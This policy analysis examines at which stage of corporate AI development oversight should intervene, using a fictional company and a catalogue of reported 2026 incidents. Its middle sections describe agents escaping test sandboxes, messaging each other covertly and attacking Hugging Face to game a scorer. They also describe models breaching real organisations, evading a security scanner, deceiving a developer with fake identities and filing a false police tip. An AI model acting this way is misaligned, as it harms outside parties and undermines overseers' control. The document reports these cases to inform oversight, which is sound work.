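# Where in corporate research and development should oversight of advanced AI intervene?

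## What are the stages of AI development inside a company?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies develop a new system in stages, starting with research, then experiments and one or more large training runs. The system then goes to testers and the company's own staff, and later to customers or the public, if at all. This work centres on a model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Parameters are numbers that a computer sets by working through examples, and a training run is the computation that sets them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts.

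Oversight of AI includes any effort to check this work and, where necessary, change or stop it. People disagree about the stage at which outsiders should step in. Some want oversight to cover research, because a dangerous system could exist long before anyone sells it. Others would leave research alone and regulate how people use the finished product. Choosing between these views requires knowing what there is to oversee at each stage and who can see it.

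### Basic research, applied research and development

Statisticians use the three categories of research and development (R&D) set out in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for countries that collect figures on R&D. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular product or use in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make a new product or process, or to improve an old one. In computing, a study of the properties of general algorithms is basic research, a search for ways to reduce spam is applied research, and a substantial improvement to an operating system is experimental development.

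The main test is the expected use of the results, so the same experiment can be basic or applied depending on its purpose. The manual has a category in between, "oriented basic research", for work that has no specific use in view but that its sponsors expect to help with future problems. The OECD warns that the three kinds come in no fixed order, and that the same staff in the same unit sometimes do all of them.

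AI companies are a strong case of this. Suppose a researcher at an invented company, Alder, wants to know why language models so seldom recover from their own mistakes. That is basic research, at least of the oriented kind. She suspects that a model would do better if it were trained on records of programmers' failed attempts and repairs, then rewarded whenever it fixed its own broken code. Pursuing that idea is applied research. If the method works, her team will build it into Alder's next model, which is development. She keeps the same desk, colleagues and computer chips throughout. Real companies organise work in much this way. In a job notice for one research team, OpenAI describes building training methods and carrying the results "through major training runs and into the products people use".

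Spending is also hard to divide by stage. When the research institute Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing power ("compute"), it had separate press figures for training and research. It could not find out how OpenAI distinguished the two, so it combined them into one R&D total of $5 billion. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of that total went to the final training runs of released models. Its estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, artificial training data, unreleased models and basic research, in proportions that nobody outside the companies knows. These are rough estimates of spending, and experiments probably make up a smaller share of the actual computation because they leave chips idle more often than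 final runs do. Even so, an overseer who watched only the final runs would miss most of these companies' R&D compute spending.

This matters for research exemptions, which leave some research and development outside a law's duties. Anyone drafting an exemption has to separate exempt work from covered work, even though the people doing the work do not divide it.

### Who oversees, and by what means

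A company can oversee itself through a safety team, a review committee or its board. It can also hire outsiders to test a model or audit its procedures, with access set by their contract. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company and has continuing access to its models, records or staff. Governments can go further than any hired assessor because they can require disclosure and punish companies that refuse.

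The mildest form of oversight is notification, in which the company tells the overseer that certain work is under way. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that disclosures about models used by staff should cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. In a review, the overseer reads and comments on plans or results. The document reviewed may be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. In an inspection, the overseer runs tests on the model, reads logs and questions staff. A gate stops work from proceeding until it meets stated conditions. Liability applies afterwards, when a court makes the company pay for harm.

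Other industries face several forms of oversight well before a product goes on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data. Drug companies must send trial plans and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts oversight measures by whether they act before or after harm occurs. Licences and pre-deployment tests are meant to prevent harm, while incident reports respond to it. Liability does some of both, since the prospect of paying damages makes a company more careful beforehand. Prevention is most valuable when the harm is irreversible. But it requires the overseer to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, a rule based on a prediction can easily restrict too much.

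A legal duty also needs a trigger, the fact that brings it into force. The trigger can be the company's size, a test result, or a compute threshold, which is a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Denain and Wu note that people who discuss compute thresholds often consider only the final training run, which leaves earlier experiments out of the count.

### From the idea to the public

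The table sets out the stages in their usual order. In practice they overlap, and companies go back and repeat them.

| Stage | What exists | Who can usually see it | What an overseer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A note, a draft paper, a few lines of code | The researcher and close colleagues | Ask for notice of certain kinds of work; review a proposal |
| Small experiment | Code, results, a small model | The research team | Review the results; ask for further tests before the work grows |
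| Pre-training | A large base model, saved at intervals | The training team and managers | Require notice; set a gate before the start; test saved copies |
| Post-training | A model that follows instructions, often a working agent | The training and safety teams | Test successive versions; review what the training rewards |
| Testing | A nearly finished model and a file of test results | The safety team, sometimes hired testers | Repeat the tests; review a safety case; set a gate |
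| Internal deployment | A working agent with access to company systems | Staff | Set a gate before staff get it; inspect logs; require reports |
| Limited release | The model with safeguards for customers | Chosen customers or partners | Collect incident reports; set a gate before wider release |
| Public release | A product, or a model that anyone can download | Everyone | Test independently; investigate; impose liability |

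At the idea stage, Alder's researcher has two pages of notes and no results for a reviewer to examine. Fixing a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as exploiting one, and a colleague might point this out, but the same concern applies equally to a lot of other work on code.

She tries it out by training a model with one billion parameters over a weekend. It fixes 31 of 100 broken programs, while an ordinary model of that size fixes 22. Her colleague also runs a security test, and the small model fails every item.

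Alder should not take much comfort from that zero. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of language models, describes small experiments as ubiquitous but not always reliable, because on some tests models score no better than chance until developers train them with a large amount of compute. Researchers call Alder's small model a proxy model, one trained by the intended recipe with far less compute. Proxies can work very well. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a model of 67 billion parameters whose performance its developers predicted accurately from proxies that had used a thousandth of the compute. But small runs alone cannot establish that an ability will grow predictably, so developers have to check with larger ones. Half of Alder's method is also a change to the training data, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which on the whole defends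 the use of small experiments, treats them as ready for research on the model itself but not yet for research on training data.

Alder then does derisking runs, which are trials to prepare for the final training run, and commits to a large model. The first stage is pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet trained for a particular task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pre-training as often the most computationally intensive stage, and cites evidence that the choice of data greatly affects both what a system can do and what it tends to do. During training, Alder saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which testers can examine. They find that the model knows a good deal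 about software flaws, as expected given how much of its training data was about software. They cannot yet tell how it will use that knowledge, because Alder has not started the half of the method that uses rewards.

A run of this size has a budget and a start date, which give an overseer an obvious point at which to ask for notice or set a gate. But the run now determines less of a model's ability than it once did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from the size of the model alone.

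Post-training shapes the base model for its tasks. It combines further training on chosen examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. Alder rewards its model whenever a program it has fixed passes an automatic check. Engineers also turn the model into an agent by adding software that lets it plan, use tools and work through long tasks. Companies typically alternate between training and testing, so evidence about the model builds up gradually. One checkpoint of Alder's model exploits 4 of 40 known security flaws, and a checkpoint from three weeks later exploits 19. These results are the first solid evidence of danger, and perhaps a dozen people have seen them.

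In the formal testing that follows, Alder's safety team tries the agent on simulated networks and gives two hired testers a fortnight with it. The coalition Partnership on AI, in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, counts a model that only staff and a few outside testers can access as still in "closed development". The testers confirm the skill but learn less about how the agent would behave over months of real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap" of this kind, in which test results don't reliably predict performance in real settings and often overstate how useful a system will be. The safety team writes a safety case for staff use of the agent, based on its restricted permissions and a second program that monitors it.

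Internal deployment means making a model available for use only within the company that developed it. Alder tested first, but companies don't have to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, notes that a company can in principle use a system before adding any of the safeguards that customers would meet. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a system read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. This stage can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

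In the second month at Alder, an engineer asks the agent to fix a data job that fails every night. The agent lacks a permission it needs, obtains it through a flaw in the company's login system, and fixes the job. The engineer notices only that the job now runs. A week later, someone reads the logs. Tests had already shown that the agent could exploit flaws, and now a few dozen people know that it will do so unasked on real machines. *AI Behind Closed Doors* anticipates such discoveries, because developers who have not assessed a system thoroughly will learn its abilities by using it. The primer's account is partly conjecture, since companies publish so little about these systems. An embedded evaluator at Alder could read the same logs, while a government office would depend on Alder to report them. By the time someone reads the logs, Alder has also retrained the agent twice on its own code,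 so the version in use is no longer the one in the safety case.

Release means making a model available to customers, partners or anyone else outside the company. Alder repairs the login system, trains the model to refuse requests for attacks, adds a filter and offers the model to forty firms. The firms send their requests through an interface, and the model runs on Alder's own machines. Customers can now compare the company's claims with what they see, and security staff at one firm report that rewording a request gets past the refusals about once in fifty tries. Alder can still log every request and cut off any customer.

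How much of that control Alder keeps after public release depends on how it releases the model. It could open the same interface to everyone or publish the parameters for anyone to download. Partnership on AI notes that once the parameters are published, the developer effectively can't shut down the systems that other people build with them. Alder chooses the interface. Within weeks, researchers, journalists and criminals have tried the model, and the public knows far more about its dangers than it could have before release. If an intruder uses the model to break into a firm's network, the firm can sue, and the court may want to know how Alder's managers interpreted the episode with the login system. Meanwhile, Alder uses complaints from users in another round of post-training.

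Many legal duties apply only at release, but real dangers have also appeared earlier. That is a reason for outsiders to act before release, though in Alder's first weeks there was almost nothing for an overseer to judge. Outsiders also need to see enough to act, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test most advanced models, particularly those that only staff use. It accepts that some of this secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets.

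## At which stage have dangers appeared so far?

Alder is fictional, but in 2026 real companies reported agents behaving much as Alder's did, and sometimes far worse. Most of these cases became public between July and October, after agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could attack computer systems, OpenAI ran tests in July that gave agents a target to break into. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they got online on 8 July and between 11 and 13 July compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. They ran their own commands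 there, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, though the tested copies had weaker safeguards than the commercial version. The other, which caused most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few staff used.

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A mistake in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible, and they began looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. METR concludes that the agents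 attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that agents joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own research systems, which the agents had also attacked. It told the public the next day.

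Signs had appeared in training two months earlier. On 8 May an agent in a training run could not complete a spreadsheet task offline and tried to break through to the internet. Within a week, other agents in training were leaving one another messages. By 26 May some had got online without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm during a test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. A second alarm on 5 July led OpenAI to take a compromised system offline. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents got online again the next day.

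Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also reports that the research prototype was in training during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. An outside reviewer with access to the training logs in May would therefore have had something specific to ask about.

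### Breaches in other companies' tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, although each model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

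One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database. A third, an internal research model, broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. That may have been luck, because the model usually kept going when researchers later re-ran it from points in the same episode.

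Anthropic had missed some records in its first search, and in August it found a fourth case, from January. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system after persisting with a task it could not solve. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) reports that the checkpoint gained administrator access, changed settings and reached an individual's personal data.

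Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the first three cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but in a later assessment it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. The cause affects what an overseer should do. If the cause is a badly configured test, repairing the test ends the danger, but a reckless tendency in the model can carry over into internal use and release. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to attack anything.

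The same contractor, the Israeli security company Irregular, had built all four of Anthropic's tests. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that an incident at Meta involved the same firm. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* later added Google. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure at his company and said the fix was straightforward. The cases at different developers are therefore not independent evidence, since several resulted from one firm's mistakes.

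The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The model created fake identities and used them to press a real software developer to approve malware, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). This is a drawback of having outsiders test dangerous models, since their tests need containment too.

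### Training and internal use

Most known breaches happened during testing, but some happened at other stages or fell between two. The clearest example involves an OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods, which became known in May for disproving a mathematical conjecture. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff gave the model a public benchmark for training small language models and told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked it.

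The harm was slight. OpenAI quickly closed the post, though other entrants had already seen the method and used it. The same model also disguised a credential to get past a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private answers. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access. It describes the GitHub episode both as part of an internal evaluation and as a lesson from limited internal use. Both descriptions are fair, because staff were learning about the model by working with it. A law that put different duties on testing and internal deployment would need a rule for classifying such cases.

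Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub episode at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, the company announced the model's mathematical result without mentioning the misbehaviour.

In another case, reported by the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training on 20 September and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and soon afterwards paused other work on its most capable models. By then it was also reviewing older records. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) relays a company statement that its models had misbehaved online during both training and evaluation, and that it had notified dozens of outside parties. The activity ranged from bypassing access controls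 to what OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's sites. OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it had found.

Some of the sites belonged to governments. Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had interacted with several of them in unexpected ways. An Australian Medicare portal was also accessed in June. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, found apparently failed attempts in May and June to hack Library and Archives Canada. It judged them consistent with other activity by OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute them. Nobody can assign those attempts to a stage without knowing whose agents made them.

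One case involved a model that customers were already using. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

### The cases by stage

The table includes the cases that can be placed at a stage with some confidence.

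| When (2026) | Case | Stage | Was the model public? | Harm | Who found it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Testing of a checkpoint | No | Administrator access to an outside system; personal data reached | Anthropic, in August |
| From April | Three further Anthropic breaches | Testing | These were pre-release tests; one model was for internal research only | Intrusions at three organisations; malicious package on 15 systems | Anthropic, on 24 July |
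| By mid-May | OpenAI model posts to GitHub | Testing or internal use | No | Unauthorised public post | OpenAI; disclosed 20 July |
| May | OpenAI agents get online | Training | No | Use of other people's exposed credentials | An OpenAI team noticed part of it in late May |
| 8–13 July | Attack on Hugging Face | Testing | Main model no; GPT-5.6 Sol yes, with stronger safeguards | Live systems compromised; credentials, data and code taken | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July |
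| 18 July | False tip to Philadelphia police | Internal use | Yes | None beyond the false report | Anthropic; disclosed 9 October |
| Summer | Mythos 5 and the software developer | Testing by a government body | Tested without the public version's safeguards | Deception of a real person; attempt to spread malware | UK AI Security Institute; reported 4 August |
| Mid-2026 | Meta and Google cases | Testing | Not specified | Hacking incidents during security tests | Disclosed by the companies: Meta by August, Google by November |
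| 20 September | OpenAI agent contacts a chatbot | Training | No | Unauthorised query to an outside service | OpenAI, which stopped the run |

In every case the model was already capable, even if it was still in training, and it had tools to act on other computers. None of the harm came from an idea, a draft paper or a small experiment. This supports the case for leaving early research alone, since reviewing research proposals would probably not have prevented any of these events.

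The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. This looks like applied research under the Frascati definitions, and OpenAI had no product planned for the model itself. A law that exempted research according to its purpose might well have exempted this model, the most damaging in the table, while a law that exempted only small models would not have.

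The cases also give some reason to look for dangers before release, because many of the models were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic reports that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three breaches it studied in depth. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that outsiders could not check an earlier assurance of this kind while the company withheld its logs. Anthropic has since published the record of the Mythos 5 case, so outsiders can now study at least that one.

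Testing is not necessarily the most dangerous stage overall. In security tests, testers remove a model's safeguards and ask it to carry out attacks. The tests also leave detailed records, which companies searched after July because they knew what to look for. The table does not cover harm that customers and criminals do with released models, so it does not show whether a regulator would prevent more harm by intervening before release or after it.

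Anthropic's wider search suggests that the concentration in security tests is partly real. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, including training environments and tests unrelated to security, and found nothing else as severe. But the scan relied heavily on AI to read the records, and the first search had already missed a case. OpenAI's experience is evidence against such a concentration, since its trouble in May began with a spreadsheet.

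### How much the record leaves out

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies whose models caused them. METR's investigation is the main exception, but it was limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response. They had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that any removal important to the conclusions is marked by a note. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting decisions.

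Victims do not reliably notice intrusions either. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The January breach went undiscovered for about seven months. Companies that have searched less thoroughly, or have not published their findings, may have other cases in their old logs. METR has separately documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder.

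Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to judge how risky each stage is, because that also requires the number of runs without incident, which companies rarely publish. Anthropic's July review found that six of 141,006 runs led to a breach, or about one in 23,500, but this rate covers only one kind of test at one company and comes from an incomplete search. At OpenAI, the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages were a small minority of the tens of thousands launched in the tests. There is no comparable figure for ordinary internal use. Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits, and wrote in September that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

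### How long models exist before release

The longer a model stays inside a company, the longer it can do harm before rules that begin at release apply to it. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives that figure and finds that companies generally use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. GPT-4's six months, mentioned earlier, is the longest interval among these cases that ended in a release.

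By 20 July, OpenAI's long-running model had been inside the company for at least ten weeks, counting from the GitHub episode, and was still available only to staff. The research prototype from the Hugging Face attack was taking part in tests by 26 June, and OpenAI ended all training and use of it on 25 July, so it was active for at least four weeks. Staff had reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July OpenAI found another checkpoint still running.

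Some models never reach customers. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. A check at release would come late for Mythos Preview and would never happen for Model 2.

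These intervals are minimums, and they don't all measure the same thing. The one for Mythos Preview ends with an announcement, and the ones for OpenAI's two unreleased models start from the first known incident or test because the company has not said when staff first had access. A long interval is not necessarily a bad sign. Some of that time goes into testing and repairs that make a model safer to release, and a rule that pushed companies to release sooner could make things worse. But the dates do show that the public often cannot use a company's most capable model and may not know it exists.

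## Could a dangerous system emerge from basic research?

Companies often have their most capable models for months before the public hears of them, and some people conclude that oversight should extend to basic research. They tend to treat three claims as one: that the key ideas behind advanced AI come from basic research, that an advanced system will first exist inside a company's research division, and that such a system could arise from small-scale research before any large training run. Someone can accept one claim and reject another, and the claims call for different kinds of oversight. If basic research supplies only ideas, a regulator can wait until someone uses them to build a large system. But if a small team could produce a dangerous system on a few chips, a regulator who waited for a large training run would act too late.

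### Where the key ideas came from

Nearly every leading language model is based on the transformer, a way of arranging a model's calculations that a team at Google published in 2017. The team wanted to improve machine translation and trained its largest version in a few days on one machine with eight chips. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design a year later, made the models much bigger over several generations, and released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years after the transformer paper.

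The transformer may not have come from basic research, since trying to improve translation looks like applied research under the Frascati definitions. A rule that covered only basic research could well have missed the paper that introduced the transformer, one of the most important in the field.

A reviewer who read the draft in 2017 would have learned that the new design translated better and cost less to train, but she could hardly have foreseen that it would lead to agents that break into computer systems. Specialists struggled with much smaller questions about the same design, such as where to put the normalisation layers that keep the numbers inside a model within a workable range. *Small-Scale Experiments* recounts that the original position made training delicate, and that researchers tried another in 2018. In a 2019 comparison, the new position worked better in most settings, but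 the old one was better for translation with plenty of data. Settling the question took nearly three years and a theoretical analysis.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning moved much faster. Developers reward a model for correct answers in fields such as mathematics and code, and it learns to work through a problem at length before answering. Reinforcement learning is decades old, but OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason in this way, in September 2024. OpenAI did not publish its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models brought about the same benefit as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost considerably more to run.

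A reviewer would have had a better chance with this one, because the method starts from an existing large model and testers can measure what the model does before and after. But that means testing checkpoints during post-training, which is very different from reading research proposals.

The claim about ideas is roughly right if "basic research" includes work with a practical aim, but it gives little reason to review the ideas themselves. These two cases are also easy to pick out in hindsight. A reviewer in 2017 would have had many papers that looked about as promising as the transformer paper, and most of them led to little.

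### Whether advanced systems appear first in research divisions

This claim is nearly true by definition, since a company must train a model before releasing it. OpenAI's research prototype and Anthropic's Model 2 also support it, since neither company planned to release its system.

But not everything a research division does is basic research. OpenAI's prototype belonged to the research side of the company, but a model of that size still needed a big training run, so a regulator watching large runs could have known about it without reading any research proposals. The claim therefore doesn't show that danger begins with small experiments. It is a good reason to check models before staff use them, and it may become a better one as companies hand more of their AI research to models.

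### Byrnes's scenario

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a dangerous system could emerge from basic research. Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if it turns out to work like the brain, and he knows he is in a minority. He estimates that probably more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance see today's large language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

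Byrnes's argument starts from the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, and the whole brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. With that one design, unmodified, humans invented farming, science and rockets. So at least one very powerful learning algorithm exists that nobody has yet worked out how to write down. Byrnes calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks that language models lack it. He doesn't expect them ever to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

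He then makes several guesses about what will happen when someone finds this algorithm:

- Training a system to human level from scratch will take something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that went into training language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could do it.
- Going from a system that seems irrelevant to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years on the calendar.
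- The developers may reach superintelligence while they are still testing and exploring, before anyone has deployed the system even inside the company.

Byrnes gives a reason for the second guess, which is the strangest. Language models get good quickly because they imitate human writing, but he thinks this also makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far past that level. On this view, most of the difficulty comes early, while the work still looks like a curiosity.

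If he is right, almost every stage in the usual sequence would be missing. There would be no large training run to report, no long period of internal use and no release. Tests would also be less informative, because a system that keeps learning might fail a test one week and learn to pass it the next.

This argument can be challenged on several points. Byrnes concedes that very valuable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after people could have found them. His counterexamples, which include wheels on suitcases, do little to establish that superintelligence is another such case. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* at the AI Alignment Forum, one reader points out that even if intelligence has a simple core, turning it into working algorithms could still take a long time. On LessWrong, another reader notes that neuroscience is an old field that has not found the brain's core algorithm,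 and sees no reason to expect it to do so in the next five or ten years. Someone else replies that computation has only recently become cheap enough for the relevant training runs. Byrnes says human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but he doesn't put much weight on those numbers.

His premise about language models also looks weaker than it did a year ago. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that it was not unreasonable to feel we are now in the era of artificial general intelligence. Brockman has a commercial interest in that claim, and OpenAI's own chief executive had just called the term very poorly defined. Still, if language models do reach artificial general intelligence, large training runs are the place to look for danger, at least for the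 first such systems.

Byrnes worries about researchers "playing with toy models" and publishing what they find, but he does not call for regulating basic research. He considers such regulation so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He would rather people worked on the safety of brain-like systems now, while those systems are still unimpressive.

### Where efficiency gains have come from

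Byrnes's scenario depends on new ideas replacing enormous amounts of computation. At first sight, the history of language models suggests this is possible. A widely used estimate by Ho and colleagues is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that gain were available to everyone, a small team could now do what once took a data centre, and another decade of similar progress would make Byrnes's single graphics card seem less implausible.

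Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain and couldn't find most of it at small scale. They describe an improvement by a multiplier. If an old method uses an amount of computation *C* and a new method gets the same result with *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*. They let *f* depend on *C*, while most earlier work treated it as fixed.

In one set of experiments, researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most changes altered the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements combined, including the move from the earlier LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

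They then trained LSTMs, modern transformers, and transformers without the later refinements, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The refinements gave about the same advantage at every size, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one.

The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates as computation increases. A model's loss here is its error at predicting text, excluding the part that no model can remove. If the old design's loss falls in proportion to *C*^(−α) and the new design's in proportion to *C*^(−β), with β the larger, then the multiplier *f* grows in proportion to *C*^(1−α/β). If α/β were three-quarters, for example, the new design's advantage would grow tenfold each time the computation grew 10,000-fold. If α and β were equal, the advantage would stay the same.

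The table shows the gains Gundlach and colleagues calculate for about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the amount of computation developers were using in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Multiplier at 2023 levels of compute | Does it grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | Yes |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | No |
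| Total | About 3,360 | |

The researchers compare the gains on a logarithmic scale because they multiply. On that scale, the two improvements that grow with compute make up 88% of the total. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, the whole decade of progress might have produced a 20-fold gain, whereas better hardware alone would have produced a gain of about 32-fold.

Most of the benefit of the best idea of the period went to whoever had the most chips, which is bad news for a small team that hopes to catch up by being clever, at least with anything resembling a language model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar pattern in a more recent case. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta had needed 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1. But DeepSeek's most important innovations work best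 at large scale, and 2.8 million hours is still far more chip time than an amateur project could manage.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that a transformative idea may look modest in a small experiment. They also raise the possibility of a method that does worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale. A reviewer who judged ideas by small-scale results would approve such a method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that efforts to limit algorithmic progress without limiting computation would probably be ineffective. Forethought calls the evidence for this moderate, which seems about right.

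The study has limits. The fitted curves start at 10¹⁶ operations, and the researchers extend them to a point more than a million times higher, where a small error in α or β becomes a large one. They report, however, that the two growing improvements still account for most of the gains when they vary the gap between the exponents by 25%. Their total also falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. They ran no experiments on training data, which may account for some of the difference because, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, what people call algorithmic progress includes better data. The study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning for reasoning became widespread.

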